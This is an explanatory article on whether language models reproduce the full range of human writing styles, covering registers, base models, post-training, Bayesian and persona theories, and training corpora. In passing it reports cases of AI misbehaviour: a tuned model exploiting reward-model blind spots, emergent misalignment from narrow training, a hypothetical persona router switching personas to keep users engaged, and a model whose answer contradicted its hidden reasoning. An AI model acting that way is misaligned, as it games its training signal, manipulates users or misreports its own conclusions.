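# Whether language models reproduce the full range of human writing styles, and how users select among them

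## Styles, registers and how a language model is made

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies and research groups train these models on very large collections of human writing, much of it from the web, which include insults and hasty writing as well as careful argument. People who use ChatGPT, Claude or a similar product mostly see one style, polite and tidy. Linguists and machine-learning researchers have therefore begun to ask how much of the range of human writing such a model can still produce, how good its imitations are, and what determines which style it uses.

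### One post, three replies

Suppose somebody writes on a town's forum: "The council closed the high street to cars in spring and three shops have shut since. Car bans kill shops." A reader wants to post a reply that disagrees. Here are three invented replies.

> Three whole shops! Somebody call the Nobel committee. Did it cross your mind that shops also shut in towns full of cars, or would that involve thinking?

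> idk shops are closing everywhere tho?? my cousins town never banned cars an half the street is empty. prob rent or online shoping or whatever

> Shops have also been closing in towns that kept their traffic, so three closures aren't much evidence yet. How many shut here in the year before the ban? If none did, you may have a point, and I'd want to see the neighbouring towns' figures before arguing further.

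All the replies contain the same objection, that shops also close in towns with traffic. They differ in style, meaning the recurring choices of words, grammar, tone and structure that mark a text, apart from its content. The hostile reply uses mock praise and a question that leaves no room for an answer. The careless reply lacks capitals and apostrophes and trails off. The careful reply has complete sentences, a question whose answer the other person could look up, and an admission of what would count against the writer's own side. Such an admission is partly content, so the border between style and content is not sharp. A critical style is probably the hardest to copy through surface features alone, because the writer needs a criticism to make.

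Some linguists, such as Biber and Conrad in *Register, Genre, and Style*, use "style" more narrowly, for the aesthetic preferences associated with an author or a period. They focus mostly on register, the language typical of a situation of use. Their example is "ok, see ya later", which could easily end a conversation but would be unlikely to end a textbook. Very few registers have words or constructions that appear in no other register. Conversation and news reports both use nouns and pronouns, for instance, but conversation has more pronouns and fewer nouns. A model could therefore use all the words and constructions of a register and still fail to reproduce it because it uses them at the wrong rates, which is why researchers who compare human and machine text rely so much on counting these features.

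A register can be broad, like academic prose, or narrow, like the methods section of an experimental medical article. The replies above all belong to the register of forum argument, which can be divided further. *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling* (Grieve, Bartl and colleagues, 2024), for example, lists abusive posts as a sub-register of social media.

Dialect depends on who is writing (their region, class or ethnic group), and register depends on the circumstances. "High street" in the forum post and the spelling "neighbouring" in the careful reply are both British; an American would probably have written "main street" and "neighboring". Grieve and colleagues count an idiolect, one person's own habits, as the smallest possible dialect. They also claim that a language model is always a model of whatever variety of language its training text represents, even if nobody chose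 that variety and the text represents it poorly. If they are right, one can't reasonably expect a model to have a wider range than its training text, which is already narrower than everything people write.

A persona is the kind of speaker or writer that a text implies. The hostile reply suggests someone playing to an audience, and the careless one suggests someone typing with one thumb. The same persona can write in different styles. The patient person behind the careful reply, for example, may well text her sister in lower case. In *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from the AI company Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a model has to simulate the people in a forum thread, including their goals and personalities as well as their ways of writing, to predict how the thread continues.

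### Prediction and the base model

Text enters and leaves a model as tokens, which are common words, pieces of rarer words, and punctuation marks. From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "give this man a", for instance, it might assign 0.6 to "medal", 0.3 to "Nobel" and 0.1 to "break" (these figures are invented and leave out all other tokens). The program picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the calculation.

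The model also learns through next-token prediction. During training, it predicts the next token in existing text, and an algorithm adjusts its weights (the strengths of its internal connections) to give the actual next token a higher probability. Nobody has to label a text as rude or careful, but style still affects the prediction because a second missing apostrophe is more likely after an opening with no capitals and one missing apostrophe.

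Sampling temperature controls how the program picks from the probabilities. Lecture slides from the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* give the rule: if the model assigns each candidate token w a raw score s(w), its probability at temperature T is

$$P_T(w) = \frac{e^{s(w)/T}}{\sum_{w'} e^{s(w')/T}}$$

At T = 1, the probabilities stay as the model computed them. At T = 0.5, the invented figures above become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. As T approaches 0, the program always picks the most likely token.

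Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, had 16 models continue human texts in English and Czech, mostly at temperatures 0 and 1, and found that temperature had no systematic effect on style. However, GPT-3.5-turbo in its text-completion mode imitated English very well at 1 and very badly at 0, and at 0 some models repeated a single Czech sentence or paragraph endlessly. Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting, according to the *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models.

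In pretraining, the long first stage of training, developers train a model only to predict the next token of existing text. The result is called a base model. A base model given the forum post will continue the page, perhaps with a reply, a second post by the same person, or a list of related threads.

Current practice has drifted from that textbook definition. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, one of the few cases where outsiders can check how a base model was trained. The team pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then "midtrained" them on another 100 billion, deliberately including instructions with answers and worked-out chains of reasoning. The team still calls the result a base model. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports that frontier models in general now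 go through a midtraining stage, and that little is public about how developers build it.

Base models matter to the study of style because they are the closest thing to a model of raw human text, so model-generated text in their training data is a problem. Milička and colleagues put special weight on davinci-002, an old OpenAI base model, because they could not rule out that newer base models were trained on the output of other language models. They compare it to steel made before the first atomic tests, which is free of radioactive fallout.

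### From base model to assistant

Post-training is all the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. It usually begins with instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, in which the model continues to predict tokens, now in a collection of requests paired with suitable answers. People once wrote many of those answers. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* describes today's collections as mostly synthetic, meaning that software, typically another language model, generated them. Newer models can therefore learn the style of older ones directly from this text.

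The next stage is reinforcement learning from ratings. The model writes answers, the answers are scored, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. In the original version people supply the ratings, but in practice a reward model, a second model trained to predict human preferences, often does the scoring. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for post-training, used a publicly available reward model to rate every answer and subtracted points from answers that ran too long. Such a penalty is a preference about style, whatever its purpose. Many developers add a round of reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where a program can check whether the answer is right and taste matters much less.

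Post-training is short but has a large influence on what a user sees by default. For the larger Olmo 3 model, Ettinger and colleagues count about 47 days for everything up to the finished base model and about 9 days for the rest, including repeated runs to find good settings. According to Marks and colleagues, pretraining leaves the model able to simulate a great many characters, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. They are unsure how complete this account is.

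An instruction-tuned model takes two kinds of input. The user prompt is what the person types. The system prompt is a standing instruction that the developer, or a business building on the model, places before the conversation, usually where the user can't see it. When Milička and colleagues set up their experiment, they found that base models simply continued the opening of each text. Instruction-tuned models tended to answer questions in it, summarise it or rate it, until the researchers added a system prompt that began "Please continue the text in the same manner and style".

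A product contains more than a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a panel of over 100 experts, distinguishes the model GPT-5 from the system ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Systems may also include filters that block harmful output. If a user never sees a rude reply, the model may have been unlikely to write one, or a filter may have blocked it.

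### Four questions in place of one

"Can a language model write like a human?" combines several questions with different answers. Coverage is whether the model can produce a given style at all. Fidelity is how closely its text matches human text in that style. Proportion is whether each style appears as often in its output as in comparable human writing. Elicitation is getting the model to produce a particular style, by prompting or further training.

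Suppose a user gives an assistant the forum post a hundred times, asking only for a reply, and it writes a hundred courteous ones. The proportion of hostile replies is about zero. The user then asks for a rude reply, and the assistant writes: "You absolute buffoon! Your argument is as empty as your precious high street!" This shows some coverage of hostility, but the fidelity is poor because people who quarrel online seldom write like this. When the user pastes in five rude replies from the real forum and asks for a sixth, the result could pass for a local's. The model did not change between the second attempt and the third, so anyone who stopped at the second would have blamed the model for a weakness of the prompt.

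One good specimen proves that a model can write in a style, but repeated failures may only mean that nobody has found the right prompt. Milička and colleagues give two reasons why a model might be unable to adopt a persona. The training data may lack it, as with illiterate people, who leave little text behind, or post-training may have suppressed it, as with political extremists. They offer these reasons as background and did not test them. Better prompts may bring back a suppressed style, but they can't draw on one the model never learned.

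Reinforcement learning should mainly change how often a model uses each style. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on the method, calls it "a sculptor, not a source" because it can only strengthen attempts that the model already makes. The book is mostly about reasoning and software agents, so applying this to style is an extrapolation, but the mechanism looks the same. If no sampled reply is sarcastic, training cannot reward sarcasm. A style that always scores badly can also become so rare that an ordinary user would think the model couldn't produce it.

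Elicitation can work without further training. Marks and colleagues describe an early method that made a base model answer like a helpful assistant just by including fourteen sample conversations with one in the prompt.

Whether a model produces a style in proportion can depend on which human writing it is compared with. The expected rate of insults would differ between replies on a quarrelsome forum, letters to a newspaper and all English text online. Matching the human rate is also not always desirable. Grieve and colleagues point out that a model that represented English perfectly would sometimes produce racist text, because some English text is racist. Developers who lower the rate of such text deliberately depart from the proportions in human writing.

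Coverage, fidelity and proportion require different kinds of evidence. Researchers can test coverage by asking a model for hostile, clumsy or sharply critical writing, and can study the training text to see whether it contained examples to learn from. Measuring fidelity requires matched pairs of human and machine text, and a measure of how much human text varies by itself. Milička and colleagues found that the second part of a human text can differ measurably in style from the first, so a model should not be expected to match human text perfectly. To measure proportion, researchers can sample many answers to one prompt or examine records of deployed products, where the mix of styles also depends on what people request.

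Prompt experiments provide evidence about elicitation. Some study convergence, a speaker's or model's shift towards the style of the other party in a conversation. Fine-tuning experiments are harder to interpret, because a style that appears after a little extra training may be new or may have been available already. Measurements inside the model can help. Researchers look for an activation direction, a line in the space of the model's internal values along which a trait such as hostility grows or shrinks. If they find it before the extra training, the trait was probably not new. Theory provides a standard for judging the proportions of styles in a model's output, which is the mix that a perfect predictor of the training text would produce.

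## What the theory of prediction implies

A perfect predictor of a text collection would write in each style exactly as often as that style occurs in the collection. This follows from how developers score predictions during pretraining, regardless of how the model works internally. Real models fall short of this ideal in several ways, and developers deliberately move them away from it with reinforcement learning.

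### Why rare styles count

The score for each token, called the loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A token given probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, one given 0.01 has a loss of 4.6, and one given zero would have an infinite loss. The losses for all the tokens in a text add up to minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole text, so we can consider entire replies instead of individual tokens.

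Write p(y) for how often a reply y occurs in the training text, and q(y) for the probability that the model gives it. The average loss splits into two terms:

$$-\sum_y p(y)\log q(y) = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The entropy H(p) is the unpredictability of the text itself, and no model can reduce it. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real frequencies. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two agree on every reply, including the rare ones. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) likewise describes ordinary supervised training as minimising a divergence from the training set.

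In a hypothetical forum archive, 20% of replies are hostile, 70% are casual (lower case, few apostrophes) and 10% are careful. Counting only the style of each reply, a model that assigns these styles probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 has an average loss of 0.80. A model that assigns them 0.04, 0.95 and 0.01 does better on the casual replies but so much worse on the others that its average loss is 1.14. A model that gave careful replies zero probability would have an infinite loss if even one appeared.

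Almost nobody posts a reply halfway between an insult and a footnoted objection, so a good predictor gives such a reply very little probability. The mathematics therefore doesn't support the idea that language models write the average of the internet, at least for base models.

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, demonstrated this on an artificial encyclopedia written by equal numbers of three types of author. A-type authors believed one set of statements, B-type authors believed another, and O-type authors believed both, contradictions included. Each article had one author, and nothing in it revealed the author's type. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each and sampled new articles from it. Of these, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% a B-type author, and 36% only an O-type author. An article that mixed A and B beliefs would count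 as O-type, and O-type articles made up only slightly more than a third of the sample, so the network rarely mixed the two by mistake.

The authors in this experiment differ in beliefs but not in style, and ten statements from a fixed list are much simpler than the writing on a forum. But the loss function treats differences in belief and style alike. In practice, reproducing the full range requires the program to sample at temperature 1, since lower temperatures shift probability towards outputs that were already likely.

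### The prompt as evidence

The archive's overall mix matters less once there is a prompt. Let s stand for a style, x for the prompt and y for the text that follows. Then

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_s p(s\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,s), \qquad p(s\mid x)=\frac{p(s)\,p(x\mid s)}{\sum_{s'}p(s')\,p(x\mid s')}$$

The left-hand formula describes the model's output as a mixture of styles. Each style has a weight, p(s|x), which determines its proportion in the output, and its own probabilities for what comes next, p(y|x,s), which determine the fidelity of what the model writes in that style. The right-hand formula is Bayes' rule, which gives a style more weight if the prompt is more likely in text of that style than in other text.

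Suppose a thread in the same forum opens with a courteous post that cites a source, and that such an opening has probability 0.02 in a hostile exchange, 0.05 in a casual one and 0.60 in a careful one. Multiplying these by the prior shares of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 gives 0.004, 0.035 and 0.060, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of about 0.04, 0.35 and 0.61. The opening post therefore makes the careful style, previously the rarest, the most likely, even though nobody asked for it. A second cue of the same strength raises the careful style's weight to about 0.95.

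That last step requires the cues to be independent, meaning that within a style, seeing one doesn't make the other more likely. Real cues often aren't independent. Someone who cites a source in the opening sentence is quite likely to cite another in the next, so the second citation adds less evidence about the style than the first.

s could also stand for a persona. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), persona and situation together predict behaviour, so a prompt gives evidence about both the writer and the situation. *R²A* (2026), a method for making models behave more like a specified persona, similarly distinguishes selecting a persona from realising it, and notes that the two need not be separate parts of the model.

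The mixture formula follows from the laws of probability, so it holds for any model and has almost no empirical content on its own. The interesting claim is that trained models shift their mixture weights roughly as Bayes' rule requires for their training text.

Xie, Liang and colleagues developed this claim in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gave "Polish" the highest probability as the next word. Xie and colleagues suppose that a hidden concept, such as "Wikipedia biography", governs each training document. To predict later sentences well, a model must infer the concept from earlier ones, and it can then infer the concept behind a prompt in the same way.

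They proved that, as examples accumulate, the predictions approach the best possible for the concept behind the prompt. The weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one behaves like exp(n·r), where n is the number of examples and r converges to a negative number. In the forum case, each cue divides the odds of "casual" against "careful" by twelve. The proof requires each example to carry more information about the concept than is lost at the unnatural joins between examples.

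To test the idea, they built an artificial training set of 1,000 documents, about 10 million tokens, from five concepts. Models trained on it became more accurate as the prompts contained more and longer examples. The improvement disappeared when the training text contained just one concept or every possible transition between tokens in random order. So varied material wasn't enough, and the models also needed each document to keep to one concept throughout. If the result carries over to style, training on documents that are each consistent in style teaches a model to pick up a style, but training on the same sentences shuffled would not.

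*The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, lists several later Bayesian accounts along these lines, but some evidence counts against taking them literally. In the experiments by Xie and colleagues, reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40%. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on using language models in place of expert judgement in statistics, cites work finding that language models violate the martingale property. This property requires that a predictor's forecasts don't drift, on average, when it adds data sampled from its own forecasts. A strict Bayesian predictor satisfies it whenever the order of the data carries no information. Bayes' rule therefore seems a fair guide to which way a cue pushes a model, but we shouldn't expect a real model to reproduce 0.61 or 0.95 even if all the inputs were known.

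Andreas describes an experiment on truthfulness in which a large model showed an effect in the same direction. It used questions, collected by Lin and colleagues, whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With a standard prompt, the model answered about 38% truthfully. The figure rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" and included unrelated questions as examples, and it fell below 20% when the prompt was full of conspiracy theories. The prompts contained no facts about the test questions, so they presumably worked by changing the kind of author that the model continued. Describing an author cannot supply knowledge that the model lacks, and Andreas adds that the model still got 42% wrong with the professor prompt.

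### What a reward does to the mix

Reinforcement learning has a different target. Its simplest form looks only for high reward, and Korbak and colleagues point out that the best solution is then a model that produces a single text, the one with the highest score, or a handful if several tie. This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. To prevent it, developers commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

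$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here π₀ is the model before this stage, π is the tuned model (often called a policy), r(y) is the reward for a reply and β sets the price of departing from π₀. The best π has a simple form, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it in a few lines. The probabilities must sum to 1, so one adds a Lagrange multiplier λ for that constraint and sets the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

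$$r(y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+1\right)+\lambda=0$$

Solving for π(y), and collecting everything that doesn't depend on y into a constant Z, gives

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Tuning multiplies each of the starting model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. Suppose the reward is −2 for hostile replies, 0 for casual ones and 1 for careful ones. With β = 0.5, the factors are about 0.018, 1 and 7.4. Applying them to the archive's shares gives the following.

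| Style | Share before | Reward | Share after, β = 0.5 | Share after, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 0.2 | −2 | 0.003 | 0.00001 |
| Casual | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| Careful | 0.1 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.89 |

Halving β has the same effect as doubling every reward, so a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards. In practice, π₀ has usually already been instruction-tuned, which will have changed the shares before training on rewards begins.

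Korbak and colleagues read the formula as another case of Bayes' rule. The starting model is the prior, and exp(r/β) takes the place of the likelihood of the opening. Since both factors multiply the prior, a prompt can cancel the effect of a reward. In the β = 0.5 column, the odds against a hostile reply are roughly 390 to 1. If a user supplied three independent cues, each twelve times as likely in a hostile thread as in any other, the probability of a hostile reply would rise to about 80%. With β = 0.25, the odds are about 92,000 to 1, and it would take five such cues to make hostility the most likely style.

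This assumes that the penalty for hostility stays the same whatever the prompt. Developers can penalise hostility more heavily on prompts that invite it, in which case three cues won't be enough. Still, the calculation shows why a model's default style is poor evidence about its coverage. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026), which aims to remove unwanted personas altogether, starts from the problem that a persona can score low under the default prompt and high when a system prompt requests it.

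The table gives every reply in a style the same reward, but rewards can also differ within a style. Suppose that casual replies full of typing errors receive −0.5 and cleaner ones receive 0.5. At β = 0.5, the odds shift by a factor of 7.4 in favour of the cleaner ones. The model would still write casually when a prompt called for it, but its casual writing would be tidier than the forum's. So a reward can reduce fidelity within a style as well as the style's share, and someone who only counted casual replies would miss the loss of fidelity.

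The formula also doesn't specify whose taste the reward reflects. Korbak and colleagues note that crowd workers may be biased towards particular varieties of language. Raters often disagree with each other, too. In two well-known projects, pairs of raters agreed on which text was better only 68% and 72% of the time.

No share in the table is exactly zero because, as *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves, the ideal solution always gives some probability to every output that had some before. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026), a paper on image generators, shows that all the probability moves to the single best output only in the limit as β goes to zero. By contrast, if a developer filters out every reply that contains a curse, cursing gets probability zero, and all other replies keep their shares relative to one another.

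The theorem on its own guarantees very little by showing that a style's probability is "not zero", because a language model gives every possible string of tokens some positive probability, including pages of gibberish. A user with the right prompt can still get a style that turns up once in 90,000 replies, but a style that would turn up once in 10³⁰ replies is gone for practical purposes.

Training may not reach the ideal, which is a further reason for caution. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the shortfall of an imperfect policy π is exactly β times the KL divergence from π to the ideal π*. This divergence is averaged over what π itself produces, so in reinforcement learning a style that the model never writes drops out of the average. Pretraining uses the reverse direction, averaging over what people wrote, so the loss is infinite if the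 model rules out a style that then occurs.

In the table's example, a policy with β = 0.5 that dropped hostile replies completely, but kept the other two styles in their ideal ratio, would fall short of the ideal policy by only 0.0013 units of reward. That shortfall is too small to affect any practical training run. So although the ideal policy retains every style, the objective barely penalizes dropping the styles it has already made rare.

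Several papers predict collapse for related reasons. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers the usual case, in which a model cannot represent the ideal distribution exactly. It makes the qualitative prediction that training with small β tends towards a few acceptable outputs, because the model can produce these but cannot match the ideal distribution. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to maximizing average reward itself, and argues that the KL penalty only opposes this pressure.

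It is unclear how much the penalty achieves in practice. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that it often makes little difference compared with stopping training early. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tried six values of β on a very small model and found that the penalty could preserve variety where the starting model had plenty, but on one mathematical task the highest value sharply reduced the rate of correct solutions. The formula is therefore best treated as an illustration of how reward changes a mix of styles, and it probably overstates how much of the mix survives.

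### Simulators, roles and personas

The same mathematics supports several more metaphorical theories, which treat the hidden variable as a character. According to these theories, a language model is more like an author or a stage than any single speaker.

Andreas gives the most careful version. People have beliefs and desires, form an intention to communicate, and produce a text. A model is trained only on the texts, but predicting them requires some representation of the beliefs, desires and intentions that produced them. He gives the example of a text that begins by presenting evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Few people believe this, and it is presumably false, but a good continuation depends on what else someone who believed it would believe. He claims only that current models sometimes form partial representations of an author's state, and that these affect what the models write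 next. In the toy encyclopedia, a linear readout of the network's internal state after the fifth statement identified the author's type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the initial state to the average for A-type articles, 89% of what the network generated was A-type.

*Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus published by the AI company Conjecture, popularized the picture. It calls the model a simulator and the characters in its text simulacra. The model follows its learned regularities as a physics engine follows its equations, and has no goals of its own, though its characters can have many. On this view, the question "is the model rude?" is badly posed, because rudeness belongs to simulacra, and the same simulator can produce a rude one and a courteous one in consecutive paragraphs.

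*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the character a model plays as a distribution over possible characters that narrows as the conversation goes on. It illustrates this with a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot has supposedly thought of an object. When the player gives up and asks what the object was, the chatbot names one. If the player regenerates that answer, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. Each answer narrowed the set of possible objects, but the chatbot never settled on one. Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge that a model could choose an object in a hidden monologue, which is more relevant now that many assistants write out their reasoning before they answer.

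The same should hold for style. Before the first token of a reply, the model assigns some probability to a range of styles, both careful and casual. Once it has sampled "idk", the rest of the reply will probably be casual. Regenerating the reply from the beginning can change its style, but regenerating from the middle usually won't. A single reply can therefore seem to come from a settled personality even when chance determined its style in the first few words.

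Shanahan and colleagues also argue that a model has no authentic voice, contrary to the popular idea that a user who provokes abuse from a chatbot has exposed its real self. In their view, the abuse shows only that the training text included abusive people. They restrict their analysis to base models, however.

The persona selection model extends the idea to post-training. Marks and colleagues treat every training example as evidence about the Assistant's character. If training rewards a reply y to a request x, it gives more weight to the sorts of characters that would write y in response to x.

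The idea that training selects characters goes beyond the tuned-policy formula, in which a reward raises the probability of the replies that earned it and has no stated effect on replies to other prompts. If training selects characters, rewarding a careful tone in legal answers could also make the model's jokes stiffer, because the kind of person who writes careful legal answers also tends to write stiff jokes. Marks and colleagues give the example of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault such as insecure code leads to malicious behaviour elsewhere. They also cite measurements inside models. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found internal directions for some traits within the first 0.22% of one model's pretraining, which post-training reshaped but did not erase.

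The strongest form of the theory is that fine-tuning only conditions the original predictor on new evidence, as a prompt would. Marks and colleagues think this is too strong, and two of their observations show why the question is hard to settle. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 received "Please write me a poem about cats" without the markers that normally set off a user's message. It continued the text as part of a programmer's notebook file, as a base model might. In the other, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a message in which a user tosses a coin to choose between an innocuous task and a request to help poison a city's water. It wrote "heads", which led to the innocuous task, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across fifty variants, its base model chose the two outcomes about equally often.

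A pure predictor would have given heads and tails equal probability. The preference also appeared in the user's half of the dialogue, where the Assistant wasn't supposed to be speaking. One explanation Marks and colleagues consider is that the Assistant's traits carry over into everything the model writes. If tone carries over too, an assistant asked to write a hostile character will make the character somewhat courteous, and the insults will be less convincing than its base model's. This prediction is extrapolated from a coin toss, but researchers can test it by comparing a tuned model with its base model.

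They describe a range of views about what else might be at work. The "shoggoth" view, at one end, is that an alien creature wears the Assistant as a mask and has aims of its own. At the other end, the model is like an operating system, a neutral machine on which characters run. The "router" view falls in between, with post-training creating a simple mechanism for switching between personas. For example, a model trained to keep users engaged might switch personas until the user responded well, even though none of the personas had engagement as a goal. The router is the most interesting possibility for the study of style, because the mix of styles would then depend on what had worked in training, and only loosely on which style the prompt made likely.

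Marks and colleagues are confident that persona selection is an important part of how current assistants behave. They are unsure whether it is a complete explanation and whether it will remain accurate as post-training grows. Post-training expanded substantially during 2025, and their intuition is that the theory did not become noticeably less accurate, though they haven't measured this.

### Where the premises give way

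The argument so far assumes a model that predicts its training text perfectly. Real models have limited capacity, and one would expect them to get rare styles wrong first. Suppose a style accounts for one document in a million and the model gives it a tenth of that share. The average loss rises by about 1.4 millionths of a nat per document. Reducing the loss on ordinary news prose by one part in a thousand would lower the average loss far more, so training will generally make that improvement first. Training pushes the model to match every style, but in proportion to how common the style is.

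Two models with the same average loss may still differ in how well they pick up a style from a few samples. Xie and colleagues trained transformers with 12 and 16 layers that had the same loss on held-out text, but the 12-layer model completed the examples in its prompts correctly 81% of the time and the 16-layer model 85%. An LSTM, an older type of network, reached 96% with a slightly worse loss.

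Limited capacity also makes critical writing hard to predict. A person can put a large number and its two prime factors on a web page by choosing the primes and multiplying them. A model that reads the page from left to right gets the product first, so it has to factor it to predict the primes. Similarly, a reviewer may have spent an afternoon finding an error before writing "The proof of the second lemma fails", but the model has to find the error while predicting the sentence. Andreas lists this among the likely causes of failure, because a model does a fixed amount of computation per token and working out what an author would want to say can take more. He notes that writing out intermediate reasoning helps, and current assistants do a great deal of it.

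A style that is missing from the training text has a prior share of zero, which no amount of evidence can raise. Consistent with this, the model in Xie and colleagues' experiments failed on prompts from five concepts that were absent from its training data. But styles are easier to break into parts than those artificial concepts were, and Xie and colleagues suggest that a model might handle an unseen combination if it had learned the parts separately. Perhaps nobody has written a hostile product review in the style of a Victorian sermon, but a model that has learned both forms might be able to combine them. This would not help with a style whose parts were also missing from the training text.

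Prompts that resemble nothing in the training text also cause trouble. Bayes' rule still gives an answer, but it rests on comparing tiny probabilities that the model has had little chance to learn. In some settings, Xie and colleagues found that a few examples gave worse results than none, and they suspect that the prompt's unfamiliar layout interfered. Marks and colleagues report that assistants asked to repeat one word many times have eventually produced text that resembles their training data. They also describe Claude Opus 4.5 replying with computer code when the user's whole message was the word "prompt" in curly brackets, apparently because such a placeholder normally occurs inside a program. A chat message that combines instructions, samples and formatting in an unusual way may be closer to these cases than to the tidy forum example.

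Finally, reinforcement learning can produce habits that no human writer has. Under the formula with β = 0.25, a reply that scores five units higher than its rivals becomes about 490 million times more likely relative to them. A turn of phrase that occurred once in a billion replies before tuning would then make up about a third of the output. Strictly speaking, the model hasn't learned anything new, because the phrase always had some probability, but no reader of human text would ever have met it. Korbak and colleagues point out that reward models have blind spots which a tuned model can exploit, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a human rater would have liked the phrase.

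Other habits are inhuman only when repeated many times. A person could have written any one reply that opens by praising the question, but a person who opened a million replies to strangers that way would be very strange. Readers need many samples to see that a model has this habit.

Marks and colleagues describe a reply in which Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, confirmed the sum in its hidden reasoning, told the user it was incorrect, and then apologised and called it true. They attribute this to a strong bias towards answering "no" to simple arithmetic questions, and their best guess is that the model was trying to portray a realistic character and failing. That may be right, but if every inhuman habit counts as a failed attempt at a human one, it is hard to say what would count against the theory. Comparisons of models before and after post-training provide more direct evidence.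 In these comparisons, a small number of internal features appear only after post-training, under 1% in one study that Marks and colleagues cite. Many of these features relate to things assistants do but human writers seldom do, such as refusing a request.

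## What the training text contains, and what happens when it is changed

The training text sets the standard for the mix of styles in a base model's output, but outsiders can examine only published collections. Many of these start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that a program gathers by following links. Each collection's makers then filter out whatever they consider unsuitable.

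### The mix of registers

In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) used a large web collection whose documents had already been labelled by register using a classifier, a small model that sorts text into categories. They give token counts for the English part after duplicates were removed but before most other cleaning.

| Register | Typical sources | Tokens (billions) | Rough share |
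|---|---|---|---|
| Informational description | Wikis, information sites | 695 | 24% |
| Narrative | News, blogs | 545 | 19% |
| Informational persuasion | Advertisements, commercial sites | 421 | 15% |
| Opinion | Reviews, opinion blogs, sermons | 416 | 15% |
| Interactive discussion | Forums | 314 | 11% |
| Machine translation | Automatically translated pages | 306 | 11% |
| Instructions | Recipes, how-to pages | 100 | 4% |
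| Spoken | Interviews, speeches | 32 | 1% |
| Lyrical | Songs, poems | 20 | 1% |

The shares are fractions of the sum of the nine counts, and they are rough because a document can have several labels or none. Commercial pages have a larger share than forum discussion, and about a tenth of the English seems to be machine-translated. A low share need not mean poor coverage, since the 32 billion tokens of interviews and speeches would be enough to train a small experimental model from scratch.

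Smaller languages have less text and sometimes a much narrower mix of genres. *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (2026), a study of South Slavic web text, found that news makes up over 70% of the texts in Bosnian, Macedonian and Montenegrin, compared with 30–40% in Croatian and Slovenian. A model that learned Bosnian from such a collection would have many examples of how journalists write, but far fewer that would help it write a quarrel between neighbours.

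Web documents are also short. In the collections that *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026) covers, the median book has 77,297 tokens, over a hundred times the median document in any of the web collections. This length could help a model learn to keep up a style. The models of Xie and colleagues needed training documents that were each consistent throughout, and a novel stays consistent over much more text than a web page does.

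The same census counted headings written in Markdown, the formatting notation that chat assistants commonly use. They appear in well under 1% of documents in FineWeb, a popular web collection, but in a third of documents in a newer collection that a vision model converted from page images. A base model trained mostly on older web text would therefore have had few training pages formatted like a typical assistant's answer.

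### What the filters remove

C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, comes from a single Common Crawl snapshot of April 2019. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared versions of it at different stages of filtering. The English pages in the snapshot contained 1.4 trillion tokens. Simple rules reduced this to 198 billion, for instance by deleting every line that didn't end in a punctuation mark and every page with fewer than five sentences. Another filter then removed every page that contained any word on a blocklist of obscenities and slurs, which left 156 billion.

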